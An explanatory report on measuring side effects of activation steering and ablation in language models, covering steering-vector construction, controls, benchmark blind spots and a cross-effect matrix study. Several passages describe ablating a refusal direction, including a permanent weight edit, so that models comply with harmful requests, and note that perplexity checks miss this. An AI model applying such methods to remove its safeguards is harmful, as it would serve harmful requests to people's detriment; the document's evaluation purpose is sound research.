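# Measuring the side effects of activation steering and ablation beyond benchmark accuracy

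## What are activation interventions, and what counts as a side effect?

Activation interventions change a language model's behaviour by directly altering its activations while it runs. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model computes from text and transforms through a series of layers before it produces the next word. These interventions leave the prompt unchanged and need little compute because they don't retrain the model. Researchers have used them to make models more or less truthful, concise, sycophantic or willing to refuse a request. They usually judge success by whether the intended behaviour changed and whether scores on standard benchmarks held steady. Side effects are differences from the original model that neither of these checks measures, and they can occur even when a model does well on both.

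The method requires access to a model's internals, so most of the published evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of these have between 2 and 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and results on them may not hold for the largest systems.

### The residual stream and steering vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each token (a word or part of a word) has a running vector that passes through every layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this vector the residual stream and described it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection, then adds its own output to it. In Llama 3.1 8B, a common test model, the stream has 4,096 numbers per token. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, an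 experimenter's edit at one layer stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. A single edit can therefore redirect a whole response, but it also reaches parts of the computation the experimenter did not intend to affect.

A steering vector is a direction in this space that changes some behaviour when it is added. The standard recipe is a difference of means. The experimenter writes two sets of prompts that contrast in one respect, runs the model on both, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

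v = (mean activation on set A) − (mean activation on set B)

If set A contains harmful prompts and set B harmless ones, for example, the resulting direction can be used to steer towards or away from harmful queries (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*). The sets can be small. For each of 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, wrote five prompts that elicit the behaviour and five that elicit its opposite or something neutral, and paired each prompt with 20 questions. When the behaviour is a character trait, researchers often call the direction a persona vector.

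Subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common and keeps every difference between them, including unwanted ones. If the polite examples are also longer than the rude ones, the politeness vector will contain some length. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that other factors that co-occur in the data may contaminate any direction derived from a finite set of contrasting examples.

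### Adding a direction, or removing one

Activation addition puts the vector into the stream:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and α is the steering strength. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. The same α in two papers can mean very different amounts of steering, because the typical size of the stream varies with depth and between models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the stream's average length at that layer. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim et al., 2026) includes a scale for the layer in its formula, but its usable ranges for α still ran from ±0.008 to ±0.06 on Gemma-3-4B and from ±0.3 to ±0.8 on Qwen2.5-7B.

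Directional ablation takes a direction out:

h' = h − (h·r)r

The vector r has length one, so h·r is the component of h along r. The formula subtracts exactly that component, so there is no strength to set. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) ablates a refusal direction at the input of every layer and again at the outputs of the layer's two parts, the attention and MLP blocks. The models then answer harmful requests instead of refusing them. One variant in the same benchmark sets the component to its average on the negative examples instead of to zero, which is not always a neutral value.

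An experimenter can also make an ablation permanent by editing the weights. This means replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r(rᵀW), and removing the component along r from the token embeddings and any bias terms in the same way. The model can then no longer write along r, and no extra code has to run at generation time.

Knowledge editing and unlearning also change a model's weights. Knowledge editing alters particular facts that the model states, and unlearning stops the model from showing particular knowledge. Both are useful comparisons because they too aim at one narrow change and raise the same question of what else changed.

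### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, h = (3, 1), and the steering vector were v = (1, 0). Suppose also that a second behaviour depends on how far h extends along u = (0.6, 0.8), which later layers compute as 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

Adding v with α = 2 gives h' = (5, 1) and raises the second behaviour's readout from 2.6 to 3.8, even though the intervention wasn't meant to change that behaviour. Ablating v instead gives h' = (0, 1) and lowers the readout from 2.6 to 0.8.

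As a side effect, addition shifts the second readout by the same amount on every token, α(v·u), here 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Ablation shifts it by −(h·v)(v·u), here −3 × 0.6 = −1.8, so the shift is largest on tokens where the feature was strong and zero where it was absent.

An obvious fix is to first remove v's component along u, which leaves (0.64, −0.48). Adding twice this vector still raises the first coordinate by 1.28, and the second readout stays at 2.6.

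In a toy example with one readout, removing the unwanted direction from the steering vector eliminates the side effect. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, tested this repair on a real model. They first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictitious characters, each with two traits, such as a preference for owls and one for acacia trees. Then they steered the model towards only the first trait. At the best combination of layer and strength, the second trait appeared in 60%, 90% and 70% of responses for the three characters, against none without steering. After they removed the second trait's direction from the steering vector, the figures were 70%, 80% and 60%. The researchers had planted these links, so we can infer little about ordinary models from the rates. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that side effects are just dot products at the layer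 of the edit. The layers after the edit are nonlinear, and the toy example omits them.

### Why might directions overlap?

One candidate explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other, so one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. If language models store their features like this, almost any steering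 vector will slightly affect features unrelated to its target.

The argument depends heavily on that "if". Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) still caution in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a successful intervention does not by itself establish that features outnumber dimensions. Features can also overlap without superposition, as in the example above, where the side effect occurs with two features in two dimensions.

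Another possible explanation is that the contrasting prompts were contaminated by an unintended difference, as with politeness and length. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists several hypotheses for why steering fails, including that it pushes activations off-manifold, to values the model does not produce in ordinary use. Bigelow and colleagues say it is unclear why steering works, but propose that it changes the model's prior belief in a latent concept, such as a persona. If one concept covers several behaviours, they should change together even when the steering vector is uncontaminated. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the evidence does not yet show how much each contributes.

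### Telling a side effect from breakdown and noise

Papers on steering use conflicting terms. In this report, the steered behaviour is the one the experimenter wants to change, and a measured behaviour is any behaviour the experimenter scores afterwards. Ong and colleagues call these the source and the target, whereas Siu and colleagues use "target" for the steered behaviour and "entanglement" for changes in other behaviours.

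The intended effect of steering is the planned change in the target behaviour. At higher strengths, the text also starts to become incoherent, which is called degeneration. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 and found that the expression of a trait typically rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then declined, while coherence fell steadily towards zero. Behaviour scores on incoherent text are close to meaningless, because gibberish can score low on sycophancy even if the intervention hasn't made the model less sycophantic.

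Researchers therefore have to exclude broken text before they count anything else. For each steering vector, Ong and colleagues look for the widest range of strengths at which every sampled response passes two checks. The response's perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the unsteered model, may rise by at most 20%. Its ratio of unique content, which catches repetition, must be at least 0.3. Those cut-offs are judgement calls. Benchmark scores can't replace these checks. Raj selected strengths that lowered scores by at most three percentage points on three benchmarks, but still had to discard 12 of 288 sets of responses because generation never stopped for one response in the set.

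A side effect is a reliable but unintended change in a measured behaviour, in text that is still fluent. Showing that the change is reliable requires two comparisons.

One comparison is with a norm-matched control, which repeats the intervention with an unrelated direction of equal length. Any large enough change to the activations may disturb a model, and without this control we can't tell whether an effect comes from the particular direction or just from the size of the change. The two-dimensional example has too few dimensions to show this properly. Adding twice the "unrelated" vector (0, 1) moves the second readout to 4.2, further than steering did. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given steering vector. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured the cosine between the two, which is zero at a right angle, and found a standard deviation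 of only 0.014. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) builds its controls by drawing five random vectors, rescaling each to the length of the steering vector and using the same five for every prompt. In a small check by Ong and colleagues, random directions moved scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

Outperforming a random direction is weak evidence that a steering vector's effect is specific to its task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares vectors for particular tasks with other directions of equal length. In Llama, the right vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, and none of the four alternatives exceeded 0.085. In Qwen, the right vector scored 0.544, above a random one at 0.175 but below three non-random alternatives, which scored between 0.612 and 0.665.

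Matching vectors by norm is best seen as a minimum control, because vectors of equal length can still disturb a model by different amounts. A model can be far more sensitive along some directions than others, so Luo and colleagues match directions by KL divergence, which here measures how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts. They also rebuilt the steering vector after randomly swapping the two sides of its contrasting pairs. This should destroy the vector's meaning, but a quarter of the scrambled vectors still had a cosine above 0.5 with the original.

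The other comparison is between different runs of the unsteered model. Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, so the same prompt produces different answers on different runs. A steered and an unsteered answer will therefore differ in tone, length and confidence even if steering has no effect. Resampling the unsteered model with new random seeds shows how large these differences are, and a change under steering has to exceed them to count as an effect of steering. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated 100 stories per condition and reduced the noise by using the same seeds for the steered, unsteered and random-direction versions.

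Scoring many behaviours makes chance findings even more likely. Ong and colleagues tested 3,432 pairs of steered and measured behaviours on Gemma-3-4B. At the usual 5% threshold, about 170 would look significant even if steering had no side effects, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries.

There are too many responses to read by hand, so most of the scores come from an LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's outputs against a written rubric. Ong and colleagues used Gemma-4-31B as the judge, and most of their rubrics described four levels of a behaviour with a worked example of each. A second judge from a different developer ranked the responses it re-scored in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated samples for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two sets of ratings met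 the study's preset standard for agreement on only four. Luo and colleagues checked an automatic judge against three human raters, found that it failed calibration, and treated the results that depended on it as descriptive only.

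## Why can a model's behaviour change while its benchmark accuracy does not?

Most benchmarks report the percentage of answers a model got right, which leaves out most of what a steering vector might have changed. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) rotated activations within a fixed plane, one axis of which was a refusal direction, instead of adding a vector. They tested six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters at every 10° around the circle. Over the full rotation, the models generally went from refusing harmful requests to complying with them and back to refusing. Yet at most angles, their scores on six 100-question benchmarks stayed close to those of the unsteered models, and sometimes rose above them.

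The clearest exception was Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores fell on every benchmark between 160° and 280°. Vu and Nguyen attributed this to other features that share the plane. Some losses on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, occurred because the model often found the right number but didn't write it in the format the scorer expected. Scoring rules like this can affect a score more than the intervention does. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, raised one unmodified model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule that extracts the answer from the text.

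The scores may have stayed stable partly because the method had almost no effect on many of the benchmark questions. In these tests, Vu and Nguyen rotated an activation only if it already pointed towards refusal. Benchmark questions are mostly harmless, and activations on harmless prompts tend to point the other way. Rotating selectively is a sensible way to limit damage, but it makes the scores weak evidence about what rotation does to the text it does affect.

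### Probabilities can move beneath the answer

Suppose a model gives the four options of a question probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and steering changes these to 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. The first option is the most probable both times, so the score is the same, but its margin over the second has shrunk from 0.55 to 0.05. If the model samples its answer from these probabilities, it will now choose one of the other options 60% of the time, up from 30%.

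Partly for this reason, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* that evaluations of steering should take the model's likelihoods into account. Judging whether the new probabilities are better or worse than the old ones requires separate measures of calibration.

### Gains and losses cancel

If steering turns 60 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and another 60 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 12% of the answers are now graded differently.

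The best measurements of this come from compressed models, which store their weights less precisely or drop some of them to save memory. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six compression schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by two percentage points at most, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. These figures leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would have raised the count of changed answers by 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

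Dutta and colleagues explain why gains can keep up with losses by the top option's lead over the runner-up, which is smaller when the model is wrong. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B's lead averaged 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit compression scheme changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. This difference helps offset the fact that, on a four-option question, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right.

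At those rates, a model with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones loses 30 right answers and changes about 53 wrong ones. If a third of the 53 become right, it gains about 18 right answers. Accuracy then falls by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. In practice the gains and losses are even closer, because more than a third of the changed wrong answers become right.

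Singh found the same pattern in 1,707 published comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The median share of answers that switched between right and wrong was about five times the median change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

Flips also determine how many questions a benchmark needs. Let d be the share of verdicts that flip and m the largest difference in accuracy that we are willing to ignore. To have an 80% chance of showing that two equally accurate models really are within m of each other, Singh's formula requires about

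n = 6.18 × d / m²

questions. With 12% of verdicts flipping and a margin of two points, that is about 1,850. If we treat the 100-question benchmarks in *Angular Steering* as random samples, they could meet this standard only if fewer than one verdict in 150 flipped.

It is less clear how well cancellation carries over to steering. Compression isn't designed to change any particular behaviour. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that where the top two tokens were close, compression narrowed the gap between them about as often as it widened it. A steering vector pushes activations in a chosen direction, so the flips it causes could be less evenly balanced.

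### Averages can hide opposite shifts

Bias tests give an example of lopsided flips. BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, asks questions about people and always offers an option such as "cannot be determined". When the text is ambiguous, this is the correct option. The bias score on ambiguous questions is a product:

bias score = a × s

Here a is the share of questions on which the model picks a person or group anyway, and s measures how far those picks lean towards the stereotype, from −1 to 1.

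Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, removed a stereotype direction from Qwen2.5-7B. On questions about religion, the bias score barely moved, from 0.075 to 0.072. This score is the share of questions on which the model commits to an answer, multiplied by how strongly those answers lean towards the stereotype. The share fell from 0.845 to 0.485, so the lean must have risen from about 0.09 to about 0.15. Across six categories, the model also switched its answer to "unknown" on 20.8% of 1,500 questions whose text settled the answer.

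Averaging over categories can also hide changes that go in opposite directions. On questions the text answered, the lean towards the stereotype fell by 0.071 for physical appearance and rose by 0.058 for religion, but the average over all 11 categories was a fall of 0.020. Li and colleagues call this setting a stress test, and across 99 configurations the change in how often the model answered accounted for a median of only 4% of the change they were decomposing. In Llama-3.2-3B, the score on ambiguous questions didn't fall in any of six categories, while the lean on questions the text answered fell in all six.

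*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper by Raedler, Li and colleagues, describes an error of this kind in steering against social bias. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. Aggregate metrics masked this difference. The paper defines "intervention fidelity" as the degree to which an intervention affects a model as intended. It hypothesises that fine-tuning makes the activation space less uniform and so entangles unrelated behaviours.

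The pattern may not be general. Li and colleagues also steered four models on StereoSet, where one option is an unrelated sentence. Steering changed the models' preference for meaningful sentences over unrelated ones by at most 1.6 percentage points, which suggests that it did not mainly suppress unrelated outputs.

Overall accuracy can also miss most of a change that the experimenter wanted. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, steered six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to judge syllogisms by their logic rather than by whether the conclusion sounds true. A model that scores 100% when logic and plausibility agree and 60% when they conflict has the same overall accuracy as one that scores 80% on both. They therefore multiply overall accuracy by one minus the gap between the two accuracies, which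 gives 48% for the first model and 80% for the second. When they steered Qwen-2.5-7B, overall accuracy rose by 15 points and the adjusted score by 43.

Averaging over several benchmarks has the same weakness. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models. The ranking of methods depended on which side effect was measured. Weak steering sometimes improved scores that it wasn't meant to affect, and reversing the vector removed or reversed these gains, which suggests that they came from the particular direction. The gains are also side effects, and in an average they offset losses on other benchmarks.

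### A one-letter answer leaves out the writing

A multiple-choice benchmark may require a model to produce only a single letter, so the score doesn't measure how the model elaborates, hedges or argues. When Dutta and colleagues tested compressed models on two-turn conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge, the models whose answers had often flipped did significantly worse than the originals, even though their accuracy was similar.

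Steering can also change the written reasoning much more than the answers. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), steering Gemma-3 12B on MMLU increased how often its reasoning acknowledged a cue in the prompt by 24 to 28 percentage points. Accuracy fell by at most seven points, the largest drop in the study. That drop isn't negligible, but a reader couldn't infer the change in reasoning from it alone.

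### Perplexity and KL divergence

Researchers often supplement accuracy with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

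Perplexity can detect damage that accuracy misses. On Qwen2.5-7B, Li and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy stayed flat up to a steering strength of 2, while perplexity rose by 30%. But perplexity is also an average, so gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others. Suppose the original model gives each token in a two-token text a probability of 0.4. The perplexity is 1/√(0.4 × 0.4) = 2.5. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, the perplexity is still 1/√(0.2 × 0.8) = 2.5.

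Perplexity can even improve as behaviour gets worse. Vu and Nguyen used the unsteered models to compute the perplexity of the steered models' responses. It dropped below its normal level as they rotated the activations towards compliance with harmful requests. Their explanation is that models learn harmful text in pretraining and still assign it a higher probability than the refusals they learn later. A check that rejects only responses with raised perplexity, like the one Ong and colleagues use to exclude broken text, would let these responses through.

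KL divergence avoids the cancellation by comparing the two models' whole distributions at each token. If P is the original model's distribution over the next token w and Q the steered model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / Q(w))

KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so a change at one token can't cancel a change at another. If only two tokens are possible at each position in the example, their original probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. At the first position, KL is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) = 0.105. At the second, it is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) = 0.382. The average is 0.24, although perplexity did not change.

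KL divergence measures how much a model's output probabilities change, but not what the change means. Shifting probability from "large" to "big" can produce the same KL divergence as shifting it from "yes" to "no". It also can't separate the intended effect from side effects, although some researchers use it to filter out steering vectors that change the model's outputs on neutral prompts too much.

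The usual practice of averaging KL over tokens can also hide how often a model's top choice of token changes. For small changes, this rate grows roughly with the square root of KL. A KL of 0.01 at each of 100 tokens has the same average as a KL of 1 at one token and zero at the other 99, but the square roots add up to 10 in the first case and 1 in the second, so we should expect many more changed choices in the first. Felicio studied 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models and found that the number of changed choices per unit of √KL varied fourfold across models and texts.

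A steadier measure was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The share of changed choices was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. Felicio computed all these measures by giving both models the same preceding text, as is common. In real use, one different token early in a response can lead to a completely different response.

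### Accuracy does sometimes fall

Benchmarks are still necessary. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that steering vectors consistently degraded performance, often very significantly, and that many papers either don't measure the damage or understate it. At a strength of 8, Li and colleagues' intervention cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 400 MMLU questions from 54.5% to 31.8%. At the same strength, Mistral-7B's accuracy barely changed, going from 36.3% to 37.3%. The religion result above comes from Qwen2.5-7B at this strength, so an MMLU test would have shown that something was wrong with the model, but not that the problem involved religion.

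A benchmark can also show which abilities an intervention has damaged. Maraia and colleagues trained small networks to predict what a model's activations would be if a syllogism used letters instead of real things, and blended these predictions into the model's own activations. They trained the networks only on English but also tested the steered models in other languages. On a multilingual version of MMLU, accuracy fell more in factual subjects, such as geography and biology, than in abstract algebra and formal logic. This makes sense for an intervention that suppresses content in favour of form. Perplexity rose by at most 5% at the strengths they chose and by more than 10% only at high strengths. The rises were similar across languages and did not reveal that factual knowledge was affected most.

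Steering can lower the accuracy of larger models too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method of steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty lowered its MMLU score by about 16 points, while another lowered it by about 3. The more damaging method steered whenever an activation fell on the dishonest side of a boundary. In this model, activations from neutral text also fell on that side, so the method steered the model even on exam questions that had nothing to do with honesty.

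## How often does steering one behaviour change others?

Measuring how often steering one behaviour changes others requires steering many behaviours one at a time and scoring every response on all the others. Ong and colleagues did this on three models with a list of 67 behaviours. They found reliable side effects in 33% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested on Gemma-3-4B, 49% on Gemma-3-12B and 50% on Qwen2.5-7B, though most of the changes were small. Siu and colleagues steered only a few behaviours but measured the side effects on established safety tests. The largest side effects were in how the models treated users and in their moral judgements, while accuracy on reasoning questions hardly changed.

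### Building the cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues arranged their results in a cross-effect matrix, a table with one row for each steered behaviour and one column for each measured behaviour. For example, the entry in the thoroughness row and the empathy column shows how steering towards thoroughness affects empathy.

The 67 behaviours are mostly ways of approaching a task, such as using analogies, asking clarifying questions, writing tests for code or declining borderline requests. For each one, the researchers computed a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts. A behaviour got a row only if steering with its vector reliably moved its own score in the intended direction, which left 52 rows for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen2.5-7B. The other behaviours still got columns, because a behaviour can change as a side effect even if its own vector doesn't work.

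A side effect can be seen only on prompts where the affected behaviour could come up. For example, it is hard to tell whether a model has become less empathetic by asking it to fix a sorting function. The researchers therefore put together six sets of prompts: ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight."), coding tasks, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing tasks, and requests that are risky or merely sound risky. They used 16 prompts from each set. For every steering vector, they generated four responses to each of these 96 prompts at each of five strengths, evenly spaced over the range in which the text stayed fluent. This came to about 128,000 responses per model.

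An LLM judge then scored every response on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. Each score is an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. For example, if the judge gives a 50% probability to a rating of 2 and 50% to a rating of 3, the score is 2.5.

### From scores to a side effect

For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores s at the different strengths α. If ᾱ is the average strength, the slope of that line is

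slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

Suppose we steer towards thoroughness and measure empathy. At strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the average empathy scores on one prompt are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The average strength is zero, so the top of the fraction is (−2 × 2.0) + (−1 × 2.1) + (0 × 2.2) + (1 × 2.3) + (2 × 2.4) = 1.0. The bottom is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. The slope is 0.1, so empathy rises by 0.1 points for each unit of strength. The matrix entry is the average slope across all 96 prompts.

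Some behaviours tolerate much stronger steering than others before the text breaks down, so their slopes aren't directly comparable. The researchers therefore multiplied each average slope by the width of the usable range. If the other prompts give the same slope on average, the total change is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points between the strongest usable steering away from thoroughness and the strongest towards it. A developer who steers in one direction from the unsteered model would see only about half of that change.

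A straight line is an approximation. On the significant entries, it failed a test of fit for 12–23% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected by chance. However, allowing for a curve improved the fit only slightly.

The next step is to check whether the average slope could be due to chance. If the slopes for the P prompts have a standard deviation of SD, then

t = average slope / (SD / √P)

With an average slope of 0.1, 96 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.3, t is 3.3. If steering had no effect on empathy, a t at least this far from zero would occur about 0.15% of the time (the p-value). With a standard deviation of 0.5, t would be 1.96 and the p-value about 5.3%, so the same average slope would be much weaker evidence of an effect.

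### Controlling false discoveries

Testing so many pairs can produce false positives by chance. To limit them, Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among all significant results, at 5%. Dividing the 5% cut-off by the number of tests is stricter. It makes even one false positive unlikely but misses many real effects.

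The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth smallest with a threshold of 0.05 × k/m. It finds the largest k for which the p-value is no higher than its threshold, then counts that result and every result with a smaller p-value as significant. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. Their thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is below its threshold and the last two are above theirs, so three results are significant. Four would be significant with a fixed cut-off of 0.05, and one with a cut-off of 0.01, which is 0.05 divided by the number of tests.

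On Gemma-3-4B, 1,124 of 3,432 pairs passed, which puts the cut-off at a p-value of about 0.016. If the procedure works as intended, we should expect no more than about 56 of the 1,124 to be false positives. That is tolerable for estimating how common side effects are, but it would matter more to someone relying on a single entry. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of correlated tests, but not all. Here the judge gave all 67 scores to the same responses, so the tests are correlated and the 5% limit is approximate.

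### How many side effects, and how large?

Steering one behaviour significantly changed, on average, about 22 others on Gemma-3-4B, 32 on Gemma-3-12B and 33 on Qwen2.5-7B. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative (volunteering next steps and improvements that the user didn't ask for) changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9. Some behaviours tended to change whichever one the researchers steered. Which behaviour they measured explained 34–49% of the variation in the size of changes, while which one they steered explained 5–15%.

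The table gives the sizes that Ong and colleagues reported. The last row, calculated from their figures, counts only changes of more than half a point.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Significant pairs | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Median change among significant pairs | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Change exceeded by the largest tenth of these | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
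| Significant changes above 0.5, as a share of all pairs | 2% | 11% | 11% |

How often steering changes other behaviours therefore depends heavily on how small a change we count. The experiment could reliably detect changes of about 0.10 to 0.12 points. Smaller changes mostly fail the significance test and are left out of the median, so the typical change across all pairs is smaller than 0.20 to 0.25 points. A pair that failed the test may still have a small real effect.

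The strongest side effects were large. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of why the model is declining a request raised initiative by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92. The second effect is hardly surprising, and a list of 67 related behaviours will contain many such pairs. To check whether incompatible definitions inflated the count, the researchers identified pairs in which a high score on one behaviour almost always came with a low score on the other in unsteered text. These made up 12–18% of all pairs and almost exactly the same share of the significant pairs, so incompatible definitions don't explain why side effects are so common. A different list of behaviours could still give a different percentage.

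The results from the two Gemma models don't establish that side effects become more common with size, because the researchers steered the smaller model less strongly. The most common maximum strength was 0.02 on Gemma-3-4B and 0.04 on Gemma-3-12B. The detection limits were similar for both models.

The evidence that these effects are specific to the steering vectors comes partly from a check with random directions, which changed scores by roughly a thirtieth of the median significant change. But the check covered only six entries of the matrix and used one random seed. The evidence that the results are repeatable is stronger. When the researchers rebuilt the matrix separately from each half of the prompts, the two versions ranked the entries similarly, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

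### One pattern behind many changes

Many of the side effects reflect the same change, a shift in how much the model elaborates. On all three models, a single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Each steered behaviour has one number for how far it pushes the model towards elaboration, each measured behaviour has one for how strongly it responds, and the product of the two approximates the matrix entry for that pair. For example, a vector with a push of 2 would raise a behaviour with a response of 0.3 by 0.6 points and lower one with a response of −0.2 by 0.4. Initiative, giving examples and explaining prerequisites first all rise with elaboration, while punchy writing and minimal answers fall.

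Ong and colleagues also estimated how many patterns of similar strength the matrix contains. If σₖ is the strength of pattern k, the estimate is

(Σσₖ²)² / Σσₖ⁴

This measure equals 1 if there is only one pattern and 10 if there are ten of equal strength. After the columns were rescaled so that no behaviour dominated just because its scores vary more, the measure was between 4.6 and 4.9. Shuffling the entries at random gave 23 to 26.

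The pattern probably arises because the vectors make the model elaborate more or less, and longer answers have more room for examples, prerequisites and next steps. It could also be an artefact if the judge simply gives longer responses higher scores, as the vectors that rank highest on the pattern are nearly the same ones that lengthen responses most, with correlations of 0.93 or more. But the pattern still accounted for 71–76% of the variance after the researchers adjusted each score for how the judge's scores usually vary with length, which they estimated from unsteered responses. Overlap between the rubrics doesn't seem to explain it either, since the leading pattern in the scores of unsteered responses accounted for only 9–10% of their variance.

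Large entries contribute most to the variance, so the 64% figure isn't the share of side effects that are matters of length. In 43–50% of the significant pairs, the pattern accounts for less than half of the change. Its contribution also differs between model families. For four core safety behaviours, it accounts for 41% and 43% of the squared size of the significant changes on the two Gemma models, but 60% on Qwen2.5-7B. Whether a vector makes a model more talkative may therefore predict its effect on safety better in one family than in another.

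### Opposite effects in the two directions

When steering behaviour A raises behaviour B, steering B often does not raise A. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The experiment doesn't show why, but perhaps thorough answers tend to include what remains unknown, while beginning an answer by disclosing uncertainty leaves the model less to add.

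Ong and colleagues found that the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of the pairs in which both were significant (39 pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 95 on Gemma-3-12B and 53 on Qwen2.5-7B). Chance is an unlikely explanation, because when the researchers split the prompts into random halves 200 times, each effect kept the same sign in both halves in 95–100% of these pairs. A stricter test, which required each effect to hold up separately, confirmed all 39 pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 with enough data on Gemma-3-12B and 46 of the 53 on Qwen2.5-7B.

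The signs still agree about four times out of five, but exceptions are common enough that an experimenter can't infer the effect of B on A from the effect of A on B. When the signs differ, a measure of similarity between steering vectors such as the cosine can't predict both correctly, because it is the same in both directions.

### What does a change of 0.2 points mean?

One point on the judge's scale separates neighbouring levels of a rubric. A change of 0.2 could mean that one response in five moved up a whole level, that every response changed slightly, or that the judge became a little less certain of ratings that stayed the same. The total covers steering in both directions, so halving these figures, to one response in ten, gives a better guide to steering in only one. A user would be unlikely to notice that difference in a single conversation.

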